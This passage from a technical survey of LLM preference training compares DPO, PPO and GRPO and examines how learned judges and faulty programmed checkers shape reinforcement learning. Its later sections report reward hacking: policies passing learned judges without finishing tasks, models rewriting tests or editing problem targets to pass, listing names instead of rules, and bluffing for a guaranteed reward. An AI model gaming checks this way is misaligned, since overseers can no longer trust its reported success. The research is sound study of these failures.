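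If the explanation is right, the gap should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

They first simplified generation by asking for two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and also judged the results. On this simpler task, using a reward model improved the DPO policy by at most about 1 percentage point.

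They then returned to full-length summaries but made judging harder by labelling and evaluating them with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that takes word order into account. To judge perfectly, a model would need to know the human-written reference summary, and a model that knew it could copy it out. The reward model brought no improvement, while a second pass of DPO over the original pairs raised the score slightly.

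A simpler explanation for the ROUGE-L result is that the reward model may have been inaccurate, since it is given the post but not the human-written summary. An inaccurate reward model would not help on any task. The two-word test is less confounded, though such short summaries may leave less room for improvement.

The steady lead of 10 to 12 points is harder to interpret. If the explanation is right, the lead should vanish with unlimited comparisons, because the data would then determine the right choice at every step. Swamy and colleagues infer that the dataset is still far too small for this. That may be true, but then neither a steady lead nor a shrinking one would have counted against their explanation.

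### Judging cycles without finding them

In their 2025 work on implicit rewards, Razin and colleagues tested a closely related idea using Hamiltonian cycles, which are much easier to check than to find. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route quickly, but computer scientists widely believe that no fast method can find a Hamiltonian cycle in every network that has one.

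Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes, one a Hamiltonian cycle and one not. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the right route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. But the model with the implicit reward produced no correct cycles when used as a policy, even for the networks it had trained on.

A model can judge responses perfectly and still almost never produce a correct one, because an implicit reward measures how much more likely a response has become, not how likely it is. If we multiply the reference policy's probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), then scale all probabilities down so that they add up to 1, every correct response has an implicit reward exactly δ above that of every wrong one. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.5, the factor is about 148. If the reference policy found a correct route once in a trillion attempts,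 the new policy would find one at most about 148 times in a trillion.

This refutes the claim that an implicit reward must be less accurate on such tasks because it also has to learn to generate. Swamy and colleagues rely on a similar claim to explain why implicit rewards were less accurate on held-out comparisons. Razin and colleagues say the accuracy is lower because implicit rewards depend on exact wording.

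The experiment does not refute the claim that training through a reward model can produce a better policy than direct training. If anything, it illustrates the problem with direct training, since DPO on a single dataset produced a model that was excellent at judging but useless at generating. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, so it did not test whether a reward model would have produced a better policy. It probably would not have here, because a policy that never writes a correct cycle never receives the higher reward.

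The results with two-word summaries slightly favour Swamy and colleagues' explanation. Razin and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that implicit rewards can fail on unseen words even when each response is a single word, so dependence on wording doesn't obviously explain why the gap would close when summaries get shorter.

### The comparisons of 2024

Before these explanations appeared, two studies had compared PPO and DPO directly. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with both methods on five preference datasets. PPO's reward model was trained on the same preference pairs as DPO. On average, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

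Much of this comes from single datasets. Nearly all of PPO's safety lead came from the Chatbot Arena data, on which PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. Most of PPO's deficit in truthfulness came from the Nectar dataset, while on UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, PPO led in truthfulness by 2.2 points. PPO's lead in coding was more consistent, and over half of it came from DPO lowering the model's score. The model scored 45.1 in coding before preference training, and across the five datasets it averaged 43.5 after DPO and 46.4 after PPO.

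Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reported a much larger gap on programming problems. The table shows their results for Code Llama 34B. The APPS figures are the share of problems solved with five attempts. For the harder CodeContest problems, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten after a check against the public tests.

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
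|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO on programs from the dataset | not tested | not tested | 0.0% |
| DPO on the model's own programs | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

These results are not evidence about learned reward models, because PPO did not use one here. On APPS, it received a reward of 10 for a program that passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. Plain DPO on CodeContest trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, so the policy never received feedback on its own code. In the other DPO runs on APPS, the base model wrote five programs per problem and the same tests were used to label them, so the labels were as accurate as PPO's reward. When all five failed, however, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred program.

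The accuracy of the reward therefore cannot explain PPO's lead on APPS, but the source of the programs might. Tuning also mattered, since without larger batches and two other adjustments PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, about half as many as DPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, even tuned PPO did slightly worse than imitation alone.

Xu and colleagues also gave a proof that DPO can reach every policy PPO can, and some that PPO can't. Their counterexample, which seems to contradict the equivalence theorem, includes a response that the reference policy gives a probability of exactly zero. Language models give every text some probability, and if the zero were replaced with any positive value, RLHF could reach the same policies in that example.

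### Separating fresh data, algorithm and reward

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) later varied these factors one at a time in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and with GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. The reward came from a program that checks answers for math problems, and from Athene-RM-8B, an existing learned reward model, for general requests.

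The DPO experiments also varied how often the current policy replaced the model that wrote the training responses. In offline training, the starting model wrote all the responses, while in online training the current policy wrote them at every step.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500 accuracy, checked reward) | General requests (AlpacaEval win rate, learned reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 32.0% |
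| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

How recently the responses were generated mattered much more than the algorithm. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points in mathematics and 23 points on general requests, although every method in a column used the same source of reward. Online DPO and GRPO were within 4 points of each other. On Arena-Hard, another test of general requests, GRPO led online DPO by 54.3 to 50.4 with the same judge, GPT-4o. Updating every 10 steps worked nearly as well as updating every step, and in mathematics updating every 100 steps still gave 58.9%.

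The size of the gain on general requests is uncertain. With an older GPT-4 judge, the win rate of online DPO was 83.1% instead of 62.8%, and Lanchantin and colleagues saw responses grow longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward length. To limit this effect, they chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward and used a length-adjusted win rate. All the results also come from one starting model.

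Even so, they make it unlikely that DPO failed in the programming experiments because of its loss alone. DPO did as well as GRPO when it used a checked reward and the policy's own recent responses. Lanchantin and colleagues also skipped problems for which the policy produced no correct answer, whereas Xu and colleagues inserted a solution written by someone else. Programming and mathematics differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

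The study does not resolve the puzzle about information. Athene-RM-8B was trained on other preference data, and the mathematics checker used the correct answers, so their labels on fresh responses could give the policy new information. In the summarisation experiments of Swamy and colleagues, the reward model was trained only on the original comparisons. They also generated all the policy's responses before each round of training began, which Lanchantin and colleagues would call offline. The lead of 10 to 12 points therefore came from the reward model's labels on the policy's own responses, not from refreshing those responses during training.

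## What is gained when a program checks the answer?

A program that has the correct answer adds information with every response it scores, unlike a reward model trained on old comparisons. The program also has no learned weaknesses for the policy to exploit. DeepSeek gave this as its main reason for using such programs to train its reasoning models.

### One problem, eight answers

One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, is to find how many integers n greater than 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. These are the divisors of 24 greater than 1 (2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24), so the answer is 7. One step of RLVR with GRPO on this problem works as follows.

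1. The policy writes eight responses, each with its reasoning and a final answer in a fixed place, such as a box.
2. A program extracts each final answer and compares it with 7. Suppose that two responses end in 7 and six end in other numbers, such as 8, which comes from wrongly counting n = 1. The two correct responses get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, 0.433. This gives each correct response an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58.
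4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a correct response contains a mistake that didn't affect the answer, the update reinforces the mistake too.

GRPO also limits each update by clipping. It compares a token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the response. With a typical setting, once the token has become 20% more likely, a positive advantage no longer raises its probability. Clipping takes effect when developers split one batch of responses into several updates, because the policy has changed by the later updates.

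*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in this way, starting from a pretrained model and using no demonstrations. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, for a total of more than five million scored responses. For programming problems, the checking program ran the code on test cases. A second reward of equal weight depended only on whether the reasoning and the answer were inside the required tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

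DeepSeek hardly restrained how far R1-Zero drifted from its starting policy. The coefficient β of the KL penalty was only 0.001, and the current policy became the new reference policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to drift since the last replacement. R1-Zero still kept improving through a very long run, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiments a learned reward stopped being useful once the policy had drifted far enough.

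### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning

When training its previous model, DeepSeek had already used programmed rules wherever it could, because rules are hard to manipulate. It still needed a learned model to decide whether a free-form answer matched the reference answer, and to score responses to tasks without one, such as creative writing.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on reasoning tasks without neural reward models, either for final answers or for individual steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that policies tended to exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models to keep up would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process.

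An appendix gives an example from training with a reward model for helpfulness. The reward rose during training while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. DeepSeek had built this reward model with some care, training it on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses.

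The appendix presents the decline as reward hacking, but the evidence for this is limited. All the prompts used to train the helpfulness model were non-reasoning questions, so its scores were not meant to measure programming ability. The policy could have lost some of that ability while becoming more helpful in other ways. The case would be stronger with evidence that people liked the highly rewarded responses less.

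The final version of R1 did use learned preference rewards for general requests. DeepSeek added them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

### A direct comparison with learned judges

The closest direct comparison of the two kinds of reward involves agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on tasks in the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the operating system. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark with programmed checks that read the computer's internal state to determine whether an agent has completed a task.

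Each policy trained with GRPO for 75 steps. Its reward came either from the programmed check or from one of three judges built on language models: CUAJudge, OS-Themis and the team's own SeekJudge. The programmed check also scored every training attempt, whichever reward the policy used. The table gives the results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over the three kinds of task, with rises in percentage points.

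| Reward used in training | Rise in pass rate under that reward | Rise under the programmed check | Rise not confirmed by the check | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed check | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 25.6% |

When CUAJudge supplied the reward, the programmed check did not confirm five-sixths of the apparent progress. CUAJudge's pass rate was 7.4 points below the check's at the start of training and 17.7 points above it by the end. The policy had evidently learned to pass CUAJudge without completing the tasks, at least as the check defined them.

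A judge with a small unconfirmed rise can still produce a poor policy. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise of the three judges, but the policy trained with it did about as badly on the test tasks as the one trained with CUAJudge. OS-Themis was much stricter than the check throughout, passing 16.9 points fewer attempts at the start and 13.9 fewer at the end, so it probably withheld reward from many successful attempts.

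The figure for the programmed check is zero because the check is being compared with itself, so it does not show that the check is right. On another benchmark of computer tasks, Wan and colleagues found that a programmed check and an AI judge disagreed on 71 of about 1,000 attempts. A person who reviewed those 71 without knowing which verdict came from the judge agreed with the judge on 48.

Policies trained with SeekJudge did at least as well in testing as those trained on the programmed check, even though that check decided which test attempts counted as successes. Success rates were averaged over five evaluations during training. SeekJudge led by 1.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, which is within the noise between runs, and by 28.0% to 22.9% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Averaged across the two models, its lead was 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1.15.

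On the training tasks, however, the policies trained with the program's check did better, with 56.2% against 48.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B. This advantage did not carry over to new tasks. With only 59 training tasks, the policies had many chances to learn solutions that worked only on those tasks.

SeekJudge's reward was also more detailed than pass or fail, combining a graded score for the whole attempt with scores for individual steps. In a test with UI-TARS-1.5-7B on Impress, policies trained with a pass-or-fail version of SeekJudge succeeded 35.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for the full version and 30.4% for the programmed check. The full version depended partly on the check, because the team had fitted its scoring formula to about 1,000 attempts that the check had labelled. A version fitted to other data still reached 36.5%.

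### When a correct check gives no signal

Even a checker that makes no mistakes can provide little training signal if problems are too hard or too easy for the policy. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a reward of 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. In GRPO, a group of answers that are all right or all wrong provides no reward signal, because every reward equals the group average and every advantage is therefore zero.

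| Chance of solving the problem | Reward variance | Groups of eight with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 99.2% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57.0% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.8% |

If the policy solves a problem 1% or 99% of the time, it needs on average about 13 groups, or just over 100 responses, to get one group it can learn from.

Low reward variance slows training, as Razin and colleagues proved for learned rewards. GRPO partly compensates by dividing each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight responses, a single correct one gets an advantage of +2.65, while each correct response gets +1 if four are correct. But if all eight are wrong, every reward is zero and rescaling can't produce a signal. A learned reward model could still favour the most promising of the wrong answers, though it might rank them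 wrongly.

RLVR therefore depends on a starting model that sometimes succeeds. R1-Zero's initial accuracy on AIME 2024 was 15.6%. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 responses contains at least one correct answer 93% of the time. A much weaker model would have learned far more slowly from the same perfectly accurate checks.

Another limit is that many qualities have no checker. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, since neither of its rewards depended on clarity. Its training also did little to improve its writing or its answers to open-ended questions. For the final R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the desired language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

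### Training on random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy rises during RLVR because the checked reward contains information about correctness. They replaced the correct reward with progressively worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, which was 49.4% before training.

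| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The policy may still have learned something from the reward for wrong answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them was largely sound. The coin-flip reward contained no information about the responses, yet it produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

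The effect depended heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards did little for OLMo 2 and Llama models, and sometimes made them worse, while correct rewards improved them. Many studies of RLVR had used only Qwen models. Shao and colleagues showed that two published methods with weak rewards also worked well on Qwen but often failed on other model families.

Part of the gain came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing code more often. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for solutions in words alone. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%.

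To test whether the code mattered, the team made the untrained model begin each response with a sentence saying it would use Python. This alone raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, which is 70% of the gain from random rewards. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Much of Qwen's improvement therefore came from using a method it already had, and a model without that method could not improve in the same way.

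### How can a coin flip change a policy in a useful direction?

Under random rewards, correct and incorrect responses both have an average advantage of zero. Even if most responses are correct, GRPO does not reinforce correctness on average, because the responses it penalises are also mostly correct.

Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as the explanation. If updates stop after a 20% rise, a token's probability can go from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Clipping can therefore favour what the policy already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was to write code. Without clipping, three training runs of about 650 steps did not show the same rise in code use and accuracy. Other runs without clipping improved or got worse, apparently by chance.

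Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They derived bounds on the clipping effect and concluded that it is too small to act as a learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the policy's responses less varied, which does not by itself make them more accurate. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which suggests that the effect is not limited to Qwen-Math. They propose that random rewards harm strong models less because these models write fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. This explains why a strong model would lose less, but it's less clear why it would improve.

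The benchmark itself may be at fault, because models may have memorized its problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first part of each MATH-500 problem. From the first 60%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen had evidently seen the problem about 2^24, among others. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general model Qwen2.5-7B completed the question and correctly answered 7.

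Given the first 60% of each question in LiveMathBench, a newer problem set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions and answered only 2% correctly. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in its pretraining data. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

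They also found that the original measurements exaggerated the gains. The untrained Qwen model did much worse on MATH-500 when the questions came in the standard chat format, which it had not learned to use. Much of the apparent improvement from training only restored the accuracy it had without that format. Similarly, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a small gain on LiveMathBench, but the model improved on the same questions under correct, wrong and random rewards, which suggests that it had learned to present its answers properly.

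Shao and colleagues' results on competition problems fit this account fairly well. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, the weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards were clearly better.

### Gains that memorisation does not explain

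Memorised benchmarks cannot be the whole explanation, because random rewards have also raised accuracy on newly generated problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo 2 on synthetic school arithmetic. They compared one from the end of general pretraining with one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training the model on more selective, task-focused data.

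Both versions trained on the same stored responses with the same coin-flip rewards, in 16 pairs of runs for each set of responses. When the later version had written the responses, its accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 points and the earlier version's by 2.9. When the earlier version had written them, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points. The number of wrong responses rewarded by chance was the same for both versions, so Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot account for the difference.

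In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never went above 23%. The instruction alone apparently made the model produce something like mathematical working, and random updates sometimes strengthened useful habits. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to express more reliably what it could already work out.

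These gains were unreliable. Across 12 versions from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10. Even the average of 26.8 came mainly from four of eight runs. The best runs are also misleading about what random rewards can do, because identifying them requires knowing the correct answers.

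*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, considers the cause unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. There is probably more than one cause. Contamination and formatting explain much of Qwen's results on MATH-500, while the OLMo experiments point to abilities that a model has but uses inconsistently.

Higher accuracy after RLVR does not show how much the reward's correctness contributed. Comparing the result with a second run that uses random rewards, on problems newer than the model, gives a better idea. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points. The OLMo 2 version from the end of pretraining initially solved 2.5% of the synthetic problems. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards raised it by 4.3.

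## What happens when the checker is wrong?

Even a checker for mathematics or code can reject a correct response. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a program that compares answers as text and rejects 1/e² − 1/6 because the reference answer is written as (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal. A checker can also accept a wrong response, for example when a test suite leaves out the inputs on which a program fails. The wrong response then earns the same reward as a correct one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public sets of programming tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

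The damage depends on which answers the checker misjudges, as well as how many. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, both at random. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so correct answers still earn 0.7 more. Now suppose the wrong answers it accepts are all of one kind, such as answers rounded to a whole number, and it accepts this kind every time. These may still be only 20% of wrong answers at the start of training, but each earns 1.0, compared with an average of 0.9 for a correct answer, so the policy can raise its reward by rounding everything.

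### Random errors mostly slow training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed random errors with a simplified model of GRPO. They summarise a checker by Youden's index, J, the share of correct answers that it accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In the first example above, J is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If p is the policy's probability of giving a wrong answer and σ the standard deviation of the reward, then p changes at the rate

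dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is negative, they take over, and if it is zero, training has no direction. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J changes the speed of training but not its destination.

When half the answers are wrong, J/σ is 2 for a perfect checker and about 1.4 for the checker with J = 0.7, so the policy improves about 70% as fast. False rejections do more to slow the last part of training. The share of wrong answers, p, eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² over training time t if the checker never rejects a correct answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Random rejections keep the spread of the rewards large even when few answers are wrong, so GRPO's division by that spread no longer magnifies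 the signal from those answers.

Rad and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial noise in the rewards. Accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the theoretical model predicts. The model also predicts that training with a positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy despite the noise, but this assumes unlimited training and a checker that is equally likely to accept any wrong answer.

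Plesner and colleagues measured how much noise hurts training runs of ordinary length. They trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, and scored the trained model on 90 other problems using the correct tests. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for a group of responses with a fixed probability. A reversal flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so at 20% noise the average update has the same direction but 60% of the size.

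The policy scored 0.890 when trained without reward noise, up from 0.487 before training. With up to 20% noise, it stayed within one point of that score, and with 30% it lost two points. These figures are uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Part of the reward was also correct at every noise level, because the noise didn't affect the penalty for leaving out the code block.

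Reversing the results of whole groups was also the least harmful form of noise for this model. At a rate of 10%, it left the final score at 0.883, compared with 0.884 without noise. Reversing the results of individual responses at the same rate lowered the score to 0.863, and reversing individual test results lowered it to 0.852, though these two figures come from only two runs each. GRPO learns by comparing the responses in a group, and noise within the group changes which responses look better than the others.

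Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. That pattern resembles overoptimisation, but Plesner and colleagues did only one run with each judge and did not identify what the policy had exploited.

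### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. The probability of a systematic error also depends on something else, such as whether the response contains a particular word. The rate of systematic errors changes during training because the policy can learn to produce or avoid that word.

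One study took a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added one kind of error at a time. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B solved about 20% of the sums before training and about 90% after training with the perfect checker.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower rise to a similar level |
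| Accepts answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

False rejections did little lasting harm. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every response written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to repeat English words, which caused the language detector to make mistakes. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

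False acceptances had worse effects, for two reasons. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, it was accepting almost everything by about step 50, so almost every advantage was zero and accuracy stopped rising. Rewarding the word "python" harmed the policy by leading it to write code that it could not run and make up the output. It answered −33.054 to the sum above instead of 79.637. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and then worked out the sum correctly.

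Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the average advantage that responses with the trigger would receive from a perfect checker. They tested this with many three-token phrases. Common phrases led to collapse when this average advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative average advantage usually became rarer and did no harm.

A checker's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. A checker that accepted close answers on only one side of the correct value initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides. But it produced a worse final policy, especially for OLMo, apparently because the one-sided error trained the policy to estimate consistently too high or too low.

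### A certain reward against an honest attempt

If a wrong answer is always rewarded, a model is most likely to learn to give it when the right answer is hard to produce. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a model that has to say whether a Python function is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure. No set of tests can prove that the answer "correct" is right. The reward is therefore b for answering "correct", without any check, and r for a working counterexample.

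On a buggy function, the answer "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An attempt at a counterexample earns r with probability p, the model's success rate. The attempt has the higher average reward if

p · r / b > 1

In the case of 1.0 against 0.9, b = r = 1 and p = 0.9, so the case falls below the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on two code models, on logic problems, and on school mathematics where the model could earn b by saying "I don't know". They measured p before reinforcement learning, and no run above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time.

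Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also avoided this, because training can raise p. In a control experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded attempts at random, with the same initial probability of reward but no benefit from improving. On one set of logic problems, with the ratio at 0.95, all four models trained with the real checker recovered from an early decline and gave the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the relevant problems, whereas all four trained with random rewards ended up bluffing. A shortfall of 10% is therefore less dangerous if it comes from mistakes the policy can learn to avoid than if it comes from a checker that rejects good work at random.

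Rewarding honest attempts much more caused the opposite error. With the ratio at 3, the two code models classified only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

### Rewriting the test and listing the examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a task that it can pass by cheating. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. One file contains the problem and another contains the test, and the model may edit both. Training rewards the model for passing the test, while a separate program records whether it solved the original problem.

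Of eight models trained directly with this reward, only two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. As is common, they had kept only solutions that passed the test. But about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, and the filter could not remove them because it used the same test. After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated before, cheated on 96.3% of the problems by the end of reinforcement learning.

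The demonstrations also influenced how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that had discovered cheating unaided, changed the target number in the problem to one it could reach. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even after the same fine-tuning.

A learned reward can counteract this kind of error in a programmed one. On the same task, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports that training on both the programmed reward and a learned reward based on human demonstrations brought accuracy close to that of training on the true reward. The policy rarely cheated, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating.

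In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), models exploited a checker without editing anything. In each task, the model is given descriptions of trains labeled eastbound or westbound and must find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tests only whether the output labels every train correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

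To detect this, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars and apply the same output again, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano gave a list or something equivalent 368 times and GPT-5 did so four times. GPT-5 mini did so 83 times at its high reasoning setting and never at its low one. Some of these outputs had the form of a rule but only named one car after another.

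Helff and colleagues found that eight models they believe had no RLVR training never did this. This is weak evidence that RLVR is the cause, because they could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models with RLVR training never did it either. Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO twice for about 500 steps, once with the original checker and once with a checker that renamed the objects. With the original checker, the reward kept rising after about step 250 while the score after renaming levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, there was almost no gap.

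### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Zhang's experiment suggests the opposite, although its errors were also systematic, since a test suite that misses a bug accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or automatically generated ones (about 105 per task). Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 steps per run.

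On new tasks, the policy trained with the larger test sets scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the original tests, and the statistical upper limit on its lead was 0.75 points. The original tests still rewarded wrong programs and overstated success by 8.4 points. Zhang examined every program that passed the original tests but failed the larger ones, and found that about half were wrong and the rest were artefacts of the stricter tests.

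The policy did not learn to make more of these errors. Their share reached its long-run level within the first training steps, and the untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output. Two other model families gave similar results. All the models were small and the tasks short, so these errors could still become more common with longer training or more capable policies.

### Why accepted errors grow in some cases and shrink in others

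*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) compares these results. In some studies, including those of Rad, Plesner and Zhang, RLVR tolerates errors or only inherits them from the starting model. In others, including those of Khalifa, Egashira and Helff, it amplifies them.

Theory suggests that a trained model inherits its share of errors among accepted responses from the original model. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective keeps equally rewarded responses to a prompt in their original proportions, so if errors made up 13% of the accepted responses to a prompt before training, they make up 13% afterwards.

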